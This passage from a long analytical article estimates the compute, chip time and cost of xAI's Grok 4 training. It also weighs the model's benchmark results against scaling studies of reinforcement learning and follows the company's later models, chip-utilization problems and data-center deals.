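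The argument also leaves out reinforcement learning's updates, which run efficiently, and compares only generation with pretraining. If updates run at the same MFU as pretraining and generation runs at a fifth of it, the full round performs its 8 FLOP per parameter in the time that pretraining would perform 16. Taken literally, then, the prices imply that reinforcement learning runs at half the utilization of pretraining. For the overall figure to be a fifth, generation would have to run at about a seventeenth of pretraining's MFU.

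There are reasons to expect less than half. xAI's researchers said at the launch that they had trained Grok 4 to use tools such as web search and a code interpreter, and chips may be idle while a tool runs. Some rollouts teach the model nothing, and a developer may discard them before the update stage, so they go through only the inefficient generation stage. The model was also too large for one server.

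As a separate check, the ranges Denain and Wu assume have midpoints, on a logarithmic scale, that put reinforcement learning at about 44% of pretraining's utilization in the body of their article and 14% in the appendix. The table shows how much the choice between these figures matters if chip time was equal and pretraining took 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Utilization relative to pretraining | Basis | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
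|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | API prices, with updates included | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 44% | Denain and Wu, main text | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | Stage times from Gao and colleagues | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% | API prices, as usually argued | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 14% | Denain and Wu, appendix | 0.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

A fifth is a reasonable guess, though the price argument doesn't really support it. A total of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP fits most of these assumptions, and the uncertainty about pretraining is larger than the differences between the rows.

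### Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate analysis, it estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity.

The cost and the electricity follow from the chip time. H100s rented for about $2 an hour, and 246 million hours at that price come to about $490 million. A second calculation, based on the purchase price of the chips, their loss of value during the run and the cost of power, gave the same result. For electricity, Epoch AI started from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, multiplied it by 2.03 for other equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and assumed that average use was three-quarters of the maximum:

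246 × 10⁶ hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

These figures agree with each other, but they can't confirm the chip time because they all depend on it. If the 246 million figure is wrong, the electricity estimate and at least the rental-based cost estimate are wrong by the same factor.

The compute estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP fits the 246 million chip-hours less well. At full BF16 peak, that many chip-hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching the estimate would require an average MFU of 57%. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical for large runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a measured MFU of only 21% for pretraining on newer Nvidia chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

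An average MFU of 57% is even less plausible for a model that had so much reinforcement learning. If half of the chip time went to reinforcement learning at a fifth of pretraining's utilization, pretraining would have needed an MFU of 95%, far above that of any large training run.

Using FP8 would resolve most of the conflict. Its peak rate is twice as high, so the average MFU would fall to 29%, and pretraining would need an MFU of about 48% under the same assumptions, which is optimistic but not absurd. If xAI didn't use FP8, either the compute estimate is too high or the chip-time estimate is too low.

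Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's chip time looks low. If pretraining took 216 million H100-hours, as in the base case, the estimate leaves only 30 million for reinforcement learning, enough to run 200,000 chips for about six days. Epoch AI may have assumed a shorter pretraining run, but it doesn't split its estimate between the two stages. If each stage took 216 million H100-hours, the total would be 432 million, which at Epoch AI's rates would cost about $860 million and use 540 GWh of electricity. Grok 4 could therefore have cost more than Epoch AI estimated even if it used fewer FLOP.

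Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used only about 9% more training compute than Grok 3, which it puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The difference is small mainly because both totals include the same amount of pretraining, and the tenfold increase xAI advertised applied only to reinforcement learning, which had used little compute in Grok 3. Epoch AI got its Grok 4 estimate by scaling up the one for Grok 3, so any error in the Grok 3 estimate carries over.

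The small gap also suggests that Epoch AI didn't interpret xAI's claim as meaning equal FLOP, which would have given a total of about 9.2 × 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning had used as much chip time as pretraining but at a fifth of the utilization, the total would have been 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the published figure if Epoch AI rounded it to one digit.

Estimates of reinforcement learning compute can be far off even for developers that disclose more than xAI. In May 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek later disclosed 100,000 H800-hours for the closely related R1-Zero. That much chip time yields 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at full BF16 peak, and a tenth of that at an MFU of 10%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is inexact,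 but the estimate for R1 was probably several times too high.

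## What Grok 4's scores said about larger reinforcement learning

It's unclear how much compute went into Grok 4's reinforcement learning, but it was almost certainly far more than went into Grok 3's. Grok 4's scores were therefore early public evidence of what reinforcement learning at that scale can do.

### Results at the launch

xAI gave most prominence to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists these scores from xAI's own tests:

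| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% |
| o3 | 21.0% | 24.9% |

Grok 4 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.8 points without tools and 11.7 points with them, so about two-thirds of the larger lead depended on tools.

Grok 4 Heavy, the version with parallel agents, scored 44.4%. It probably had tools, since xAI headed its chart for the full exam "with Python and Internet tools", although the same article describes the score as one without tools. The figure xAI advertised most, 50.7%, is Heavy's score on the text-only subset, so it isn't comparable with other models' scores on the full exam.

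Each visual puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 gives a few examples of a grid changing according to an unstated rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. Grok 4 scored 15.9%, against about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4. People find these puzzles much easier. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

On Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Grok 4 finished with an average net worth of $4,694 after selling 4,569 units. Claude Opus 4 finished with $2,077 after selling 1,412 units, and the human baseline was $844 and 344 units. xAI averaged only five runs and didn't publish the spread, so one or two very good runs could account for much of the lead.

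### Independent tests and everyday use

The ARC-AGI-2 score is the best supported of these results because, according to Notebookcheck, xAI asked the test's organizer, ARC Prize, to run the test. ARC Prize tests commercial models on unpublished tasks, although it has to send those tasks to the developer's servers. It said that scores below 10% are noisy and that Grok 4 had scored above that noise. xAI's claim of "nearly double" the previous best is therefore less exact than it sounds, but the improvement was real.

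Grok 4 was also expensive to run. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, it cost $2 to $4 per task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, scored 9.9% at $0.73 per task. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 led by about two points at twice the cost.

Grok 4's other leads were narrower. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 73 on an index that combines several benchmarks, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 and Claude Opus 4 at 64. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* described it as "slightly ahead". These index scores can't be compared with recent ones because the firm later dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* explains.

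METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against that time to find its time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Grok 4's horizon was about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But at an 80% success rate, Grok 4's horizon fell to about 15 minutes, shorter than the 20 minutes of o3 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 could do some long tasks that the others couldn't, but it was less reliable on short ones.

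xAI paid for the most detailed outside evaluation, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, though Epoch AI kept editorial control. On three high school competitions with 105 problems in total, Grok 4 scored 88% and the best earlier models 85%, a difference of about three problems. On the main part of FrontierMath, a private set of much harder problems, it scored 14% and 12% in two runs, behind only o4-mini. It solved six problems that no model had solved in Epoch AI's earlier runs, but only one of the 48 in the hardest tier.

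Grok 4 did worse on proofs. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graders at the independent project MathArena gave it 12%, or 21% with a prompt that xAI suggested, all of it partial credit. xAI's own graders had given Grok 4 Heavy 61.9% on the USAMO, an American contest of similar difficulty. Heavy's parallel attempts can't fully explain the gap, since MathArena selected the best of 32 answers to each problem. Epoch AI objected to xAI's AIME and HMMT scores that used Python, because those contests are meant to be done by hand.

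The difference between Grok 4's scores on short answers and on proofs fits xAI's reliance on training tasks with checkable answers, since software can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language.

Early users found Grok 4 weaker than its scores suggested. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, called it a major technical achievement but "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked", meaning that xAI had tuned it too closely to benchmarks. On Yupp, where people compare models' answers to prompts they wrote, it ranked near the middle and below Grok 3. Yupp attributed this to slow responses, so the ranking may not reflect only the quality of its answers. Two mathematicians who worked with Epoch AI thought Grok 4 was excellent at searching the literature but inadequate at research-level proofs.

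### What the training chart leaves out

xAI's release post has a chart called "Performance over training" that seems to show the returns to reinforcement learning directly. The vertical axis gives the share of text-only exam questions that the model answered correctly in a single attempt. The horizontal axis has the label "Compute" and no units. There are three series: without tools, with tools, and "TTC", presumably test-time compute. The post says that performance improved smoothly over the run.

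The chart's compute axis has no units, so nobody can calculate from it how much the score rose with each tenfold increase in compute. A ten-point rise in the score without tools would mean ten points per tenfold increase if the axis covered a tenfold increase, but only a little over three if it covered a thousandfold increase. The chart also doesn't show whether the compute includes pretraining.

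The chart also mixes two kinds of spending. Lambert liked it as an example of training and test-time compute both raising scores, but a developer pays for training once and for test-time compute with every answer. A point in the "TTC" (test-time compute) series therefore doesn't show a further return on training.

Even a properly labeled chart would show results for only one exam. xAI had expanded its training tasks to many more subjects, which may have helped especially on a broad exam with definite answers. Scores for proof-writing or everyday usefulness might have risen much less.

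More generally, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that raw scores on open-ended tasks, unlike pretraining loss, don't keep a stable meaning as compute grows.

The paper instead uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing attempts with each other. If one system makes ten independent attempts at a task and an identical system makes one, the first system will produce the best attempt ten times out of eleven. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so repeating a task adds 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, if something can pick out the best attempt. A method that adds fewer points for the same increase uses compute less efficiently than repetition. xAI's chart has no such reference line.

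### Which comparisons separate the causes

xAI gave Grok 4 more reinforcement learning, but it also widened the training data, taught the model to use tools and added parallel attempts in the Heavy version. The model may have reasoned for longer than Grok 3, too. Some of these changes are easier to isolate than others:

| Change | Closest available comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | Grok 4 with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam | 13.2 points |
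| Parallel attempts | Grok 4 Heavy and Grok 4, both with tools, on the same exam | 5.8 points |
| Search over candidate solutions | Grok 4 inside a search program and alone on ARC-AGI-2 | 10.0 points |
| Longer reasoning | None | Unknown |
| Wider training data | None | Unknown |
| More reinforcement learning compute | The series without tools in xAI's training chart | Unknown, because the axis has no units |

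Comparing one model's scores on the same questions with and without tools isolates the effect of tools fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 5.3 points from tools and o3 gained 3.9. Grok 4 had probably learned to use tools better during reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit of that training appears only in the scores with tools. Web access can also let a model find answers online. Epoch AI had trouble testing Grok 4 Heavy because the model often found published write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve by itself.

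The search result comes from outside xAI. Eric Pang built a system in which a language model writes small programs to solve each ARC puzzle and then improves the promising ones. He tried several models and chose Grok 4. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reports that the system scored 26.0% at $3.97 per task, compared with 16.0% at $2.17 for Grok 4 alone. Spending 1.8 times as much on each puzzle added ten points without further training, which is more than Grok 4's lead over Claude Opus 4.

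Comparing Grok 3's reasoning mode with Grok 4 without tools would come closest to measuring the effect of the larger reinforcement learning stage, since xAI showed the same amount of pretraining for both. The comparison would still combine the effects of compute, data and reasoning length. To isolate the effect of compute, xAI would need to train two copies of the model on the same tasks for different lengths of time, then test them with the same token limit. xAI may well have such results, because the training chart must come from saved versions of the model, but it hasn't published them in a usable form.

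It is even harder to isolate the effect of larger reinforcement learning by comparing Grok 4 with other companies' models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining compute can perform very differently, partly because they differ in later training, data selection and timing.

### Ord's exchange rates

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford made the best-known pessimistic case in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which show scores on AIME competition problems against compute on a logarithmic axis.

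For o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much test-time compute. The o3 chart has a slope similar to o1's for reinforcement learning, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

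Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times the test-time compute improves performance about as much as 100 times the training compute, which was roughly the increase between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute for the same gain, matching one of those steps takes a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

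Such poor returns had mattered little while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. In Ord's example, increasing it tenfold from 1% of pretraining to 10% raises total training cost by only about 9%. He took xAI's slide as the point where increases stopped being so small. Once reinforcement learning equals pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Cost would grow by that much if xAI meant equal chip time, but total FLOP would grow by less.

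The argument that cheap growth is ending seems sound. The figure of a million is much less certain, because it multiplies several rough exchange rates, and the slopes for reinforcement learning come from one company and one type of test. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as test-time compute instead of twice as many, the figure would fall to about 32,000. The calculation also assumes that training methods don't change. Ord was unsure how much cheap growth remained. In the October version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he thought one more jump from a tenfold increase was possible, while the later paper allows for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times.

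### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, whose study is known as ScaleRL, ran controlled experiments instead of reading slopes off other people's charts. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps with 16 attempts per problem, and fitted this curve:

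R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It scores about 24% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and 60% after a million. The tenfold increases add 16, 16 and 3 points. Someone who saw only the first 100,000 hours could easily mistake the curve for a straight line and expect another 16 points from the next tenfold increase.

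Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. They also found that training methods have different performance ceilings. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers, for example, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as problem order, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A method that looks better in a small run can therefore end up worse in a large one. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* called the study the first definitive paper on the subject.

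Model size also mattered a great deal. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters matched the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). This should favor a model as large as Grok 4.

Applying the fitted numbers to Grok 4 would be risky, though. A run of 100,000 GB200-hours equals about 250,000 H100-hours. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning took as much chip time as Grok 3's estimated pretraining, it was almost 900 times larger than that run. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores rose steadily on the separate AIME 2024 contest too, but that is still competition mathematics.

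### Newer studies from 2026

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess to study how the two stages interact. Its models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They learned first from records of human games, then from worked examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles, earning a reward only if every move was right.

Within the range the chess experiments covered, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a fixed number of points for a given model, and models with more pretraining gained more. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also changed with the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If xAI gave the two stages equal chip time and reinforcement learning ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilization, reinforcement learning accounted for about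 17% of Grok 4's FLOP. That is within the 5% to 32% range, but the experiments used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for pretraining, millions of times less than Grok 3, so they aren't enough to judge whether xAI chose well.

The chess study also measured how often a model solved a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely raised this rate and sometimes slightly lowered it, even as success on a single attempt kept rising. Much of the training seems to have made the models more likely to choose moves they could already find. To that extent, reinforcement learning and parallel attempts provide the same benefit, so their gains won't simply add up. On hard puzzles, though, the training sometimes led a model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before.

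Most of the chess runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a related problem with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. It fitted two formulas to the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350 on five benchmarks. Both described the observed training well, so the data can't show which one will hold at ten or a hundred times the compute.

Grok 4's scores are broadly compatible with all of this work. Ord's slope implies a gain of about 16 points on AIME problems for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Grok 3 scored 77.3% on the 2025 contest with one attempt, so the slope predicts about 93% for Grok 4, or somewhat less if scores flatten near the top. Epoch AI's 88% for Grok 4 covers that contest and two others, at least one of them harder, so the prediction is about right. But Grok 4's better data and longer reasoning could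 have produced the same rise. A curve with a ceiling would also fit these two points as well as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

### An effective method or an expensive lead

Lambert saw no sign that reinforcement learning was close to its limit. He thought it had produced some of the fastest benchmark progress yet, and leading labs were committing large resources to it. Grok 4 partly supports this view. With about as much pretraining as Grok 3, it took first place on several independent tests, including puzzles whose answers it couldn't have memorized. Epoch AI was impressed that such a young company had reached the frontier in mathematics.

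On the pessimistic reading, xAI spent a lot for leads that were small or short-lived. If reinforcement learning took as much chip time as pretraining, it cost about $430 million at the rental rate of $2 an hour that Epoch AI used. Grok 4 led by three points on competition mathematics and by three on Artificial Analysis's index. Its lead on METR's time horizon measure ended within a month, when METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its lead on ARC-AGI-2 lasted longer, but ARC Prize reported that by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, more than twice Grok 4's score for about the same cost. Current models are far beyond Grok 4. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, nearly nine times Grok 4's.

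A short lead is weak evidence against reinforcement learning itself, because xAI's rivals were scaling it too. It is better evidence of how efficiently xAI used its chips. Epoch AI called the result a "clear—but incremental" step forward and noted that returns to compute had always diminished in this way.

The weak everyday results are a more serious objection because they suggest that much of the gain was on tasks close to the kinds that software can grade. If so, more compute alone would mostly make the model better at exams. xAI seems to have seen this limitation too, since it promised in its release post to move from "verifiable rewards in controlled domains" to complex real-world problems.

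## xAI after Grok 4: smaller models, low chip utilization and a delayed Grok 5

Since releasing Grok 4, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) has bought several times as many chips but released smaller models. Musk said Grok 3 and Grok 4 each had 3 trillion parameters. As of early December 2026, 17 months after Grok 4 came out, the company had not released a model that he described as larger.

### Down to half a trillion parameters and back up

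In mid-2026, the model that handled Grok's everyday traffic on X had about half a trillion parameters, a sixth as many as Grok 4. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) calls it v8-small and reports that the next model, V9, had 1.5 trillion parameters. Musk had said that Grok 4 was based on version six of the foundation model, so both newer models were from later generations. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) calls V9 "V9-Medium", which suggests that the company had a larger version in mind.

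SpaceXAI trained V9 further on data from Cursor, a coding-software company that SpaceX was buying, and released the result as Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Later models grew again, but slowly:

| Model | Status | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Released February and July 2025 | 3 trillion |
| v8-small | In use on X in mid-2026 | 0.5 trillion |
| Grok 4.5 | Released July 2026 | 1.5 trillion |
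| Grok 4.6 | Released 12 August 2026 | 1.5 trillion |
| Grok 4.7 | Released 21 September 2026 | 2.1 trillion |
| Grok 4.8 | In beta testing in early December 2026 | 2.5 trillion |
| Grok 5 | Unreleased | 6 trillion, as announced |

These sizes come mostly from Musk's public remarks, reported by outlets such as tbreak in *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*. They are presumably total parameter counts, and he hasn't said what share is active in any of these models.

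A smaller model can take as much compute to train as a larger one. Pretraining compute depends on active parameters multiplied by tokens, so Grok 4.5 would match Grok 3's pretraining compute if the same share of its parameters were active and SpaceXAI trained it on twice as many tokens. It would also cost about half as much per token to run. Lower running costs seem to have been a large part of the smaller model's appeal. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Grok 4.

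Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok* cites a leaderboard on which Grok 4.5 cost about $0.13 per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $1.57. Grok 4.5 ranked ninth and had the lowest coding score of any model listed. On DeepSWE, a test of fixing real software problems, it scored 53% and Fable scored 70%. Cursor disclosed that a copy of its own code had accidentally ended up in the training data, which inflated Grok 4.5's score on Cursor's in-house benchmark. Musk conceded that Fable was "definitely better" but argued that most tasks don't need a model that good.

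Grok 4.6 did much better a month later without being any larger. It scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, which measures how well models use tools and complete multi-step tasks, and tied Claude Opus 5 for first place, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The coding company Cognition placed it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. tbreak reported that the main changes from Grok 4.5 were in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from more pretraining.

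For Grok 4.7, SpaceX did credit a new base model, along with harder reinforcement learning tasks that the model worked on for longer. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that in SpaceX's own tests the model easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design, but lost to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would surpass every existing model. A week before the release, he said instead that it would roughly match Opus 5.0, though Anthropic had already released Opus 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Even so, a 2-trillion-parameter model that could compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 models was almost certainly far more capable than the 3-trillion-parameter Grok 4.

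### Grok 5's missed date

In November 2025, Musk announced that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and that xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. IBTimes UK reported that he told investors it would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin". On 7 December 2026 it was still unreleased, at least eight months late.

The plan also became less definite. On 8 April, Musk said Colossus 2, the company's newer and larger data center, was training seven models at once, including one of 6 trillion parameters and one of 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In August, he said he wanted to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years.

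Grok 4.8 was also late. In mid-September, Musk said that its training would finish within the week. He must have meant pretraining, because he reported on 10 November that the model had entered reinforcement learning. He then promised a limited release with one or two more weeks of polishing. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, found no official date, price or benchmark score as of 6 December, only a rumor that the model would launch on the 9th.

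Asked on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 would beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). He thought Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5, perhaps within two or three months. His forecasts for Grok have often been wrong, but his admission about Grok 4.8 is more credible because he had an incentive to say the opposite.

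Some of the delay came from turmoil inside the company. In March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Fortune (2026) reported that nine of his 11 fellow founders had left by then. The company had also lost people who knew how its training systems worked, and those systems were performing badly.

### The memo on chip utilization

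Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* first reported xAI's low chip utilization in April 2026. It describes an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of the AI business. Nicolls wrote that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its chips was "embarrassingly low". He planned to improve that performance significantly within two months.

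A person who had seen the data told The Information that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, when the company had about 500,000 Nvidia chips. Business Insider's article, which The Information credits with reporting the memo first, doesn't give a utilization figure. The evidence for poor utilization is strong, because an executive described it in the memo to his staff, but the 11% figure depends on one anonymous person's account.

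A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts Meta and Google at 43 to 46%. Those values would be remarkably high as averages over all the work the two companies' chips do, so they may describe individual pretraining runs. If so, comparing them with xAI's fleet-wide average makes xAI look worse than it was.

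Wccftech also converts the 11% into about 60,000 chips in use out of 550,000, but MFU doesn't measure the share of chips in use. A chip can be in use all day and still have a low MFU if it spends most of its time waiting for data. Since nobody reaches 100%, the fairer comparison is with a well-run cluster. At an MFU of 11%, 500,000 chips do as much useful arithmetic as 137,500 chips of the same type at 40%.

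The Information attributes part of the low utilization to how researchers work. They start a large experiment, then stop to study the results and decide what to do next, and the chips are used less in the meantime. But every developer faces this, so it can't explain why xAI's utilization was so much lower than its rivals'.

### Redoing the Grok 3 estimate at 11%

The base case for Grok 3's pretraining assumed an MFU of 40%. Replacing that with 11% and leaving the 100,000 H100s and 90 days unchanged gives:

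100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.11 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is only four times the estimate for GPT-4, down from 15 times. The number of chip-hours and the cost are the same in both cases. Colossus had about 13 times the peak arithmetic rate of the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, so xAI would have wasted most of its hardware advantage.

A total this low would also reduce Grok 3's implied training data to an ordinary amount, about 19 trillion tokens if a quarter of its parameters were active.

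The calculation shows how far the estimate would fall if xAI had been this inefficient all along. But it doesn't correct the estimate, because the memo describes different hardware, about 15 months after Grok 3's pretraining ended in January 2025. That pretraining ran on one type of chip in one building. By the time of the memo, the company had about five times as many chips, of several generations, at more than one site.

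The chips were probably doing different work, too. xAI had greatly expanded reinforcement learning for Grok 4, and that runs at a lower MFU than pretraining. Suppose that the company spent a fifth of its chip time on pretraining at an MFU of 35% and half on reinforcement learning at 8%, and that the remaining chips sat idle between jobs:

0.2 × 35% + 0.5 × 8% + 0.3 × 0% = 11%

xAI could therefore average 11% across its fleet and still use its chips reasonably well in pretraining. Nobody outside the company knows the real proportions, or whether the average includes idle chips.

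It's also unclear which peak rate the company used. If it used the FP8 peak, which is twice the BF16 peak, 11% would equal 22% of the BF16 peak, and the same calculation would give Grok 3 about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or eight times GPT-4's training compute.

On the other hand, 40% was only an assumption based on what other labs achieved, and xAI had no experience with a cluster this large. The memo is a good reason to take an MFU of 20 or 30% seriously for that run, which would mean 1.5 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An MFU as low as 11% seems unlikely for a single pretraining job, but possible.

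### Rewriting the training software

The company responded by replacing much of its software. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), it switched from JAX and SGLang to its own systems written in C and C++. JAX is Google's toolkit for writing programs that run on AI chips, and SGLang is an open-source program for generating text from a model efficiently. 新智元 reports that the rewrite covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and model serving, took six to eight months, and involved engineers who had written software for SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

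General-purpose tools have to support many kinds of models and chips. A company that writes its own tools can tailor them to one model design and one network, for example by sending data between chips while they are still calculating, so the chips spend less time waiting. This could matter most for reinforcement learning, where the same job has to generate rollouts, grade them and update the model. But engineers must rebuild and debug features that the old tools already had. Musk gave the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer.

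Grok 4.8 is the first model that Musk has said was trained on the new software. The two months that Nicolls gave himself ended in June, but the company hasn't released a new MFU figure, so we can't yet tell whether the rewrite worked.

Low utilization could by itself explain much of Grok 5's delay. If Grok 5 has twice as many active parameters as Grok 3 and SpaceXAI trains it on twice as many tokens, it would take four times as much compute, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP based on an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. With 200,000 GB200s, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, pretraining would take 70 days at an MFU of 40% and 255 days at 11%. That difference of about six months is enough to move a release from spring to winter. These inputs are guesses, and in a cluster that was training seven models at once, each model could use only part of the capacity.

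### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

In May 2026, the company agreed to rent the original Colossus to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, gives the terms as 300 MW of capacity and about 220,000 chips, for a fee that would rise to $1.25 billion a month. After an initial period, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Social Media Today reported that SpaceX's prospectus for its share offering put the payments at $15 billion a year, which is the same rate.

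Sources disagree about how many chips the deal covers. 新智元 cites a SpaceX filing for a total of about 325,000 and reports that Colossus 2 also supplies Anthropic. The smaller number matches the chip count at the original site alone, so the larger one may include chips SpaceX added to the deal from Colossus 2.

Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had rented out the site after its own teams had trouble using it. According to the summary in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the company ran into network delays when it tried to connect the Memphis site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's network equipment was also aging, and its chips came from different generations, whereas the newer facilities used only Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

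Distance between sites can slow training because the chips have to keep exchanging results. A signal takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fiber. That delay hardly matters if each site trains its own copy of the model and the copies exchange updates every few seconds, but it is a serious problem if one copy is spread across sites, because the chips then have to wait for each other at every layer. Even with separate copies, the updates of a model this size are large, so an old or low-bandwidth link could slow every training step.

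Mixing chips wastes time in a similar way. If a GB200 gets the same work as an H100, it finishes early and sits idle for about 60% of each step. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but balancing the load across 30,000 new chips and 200,000 old ones takes careful programming.

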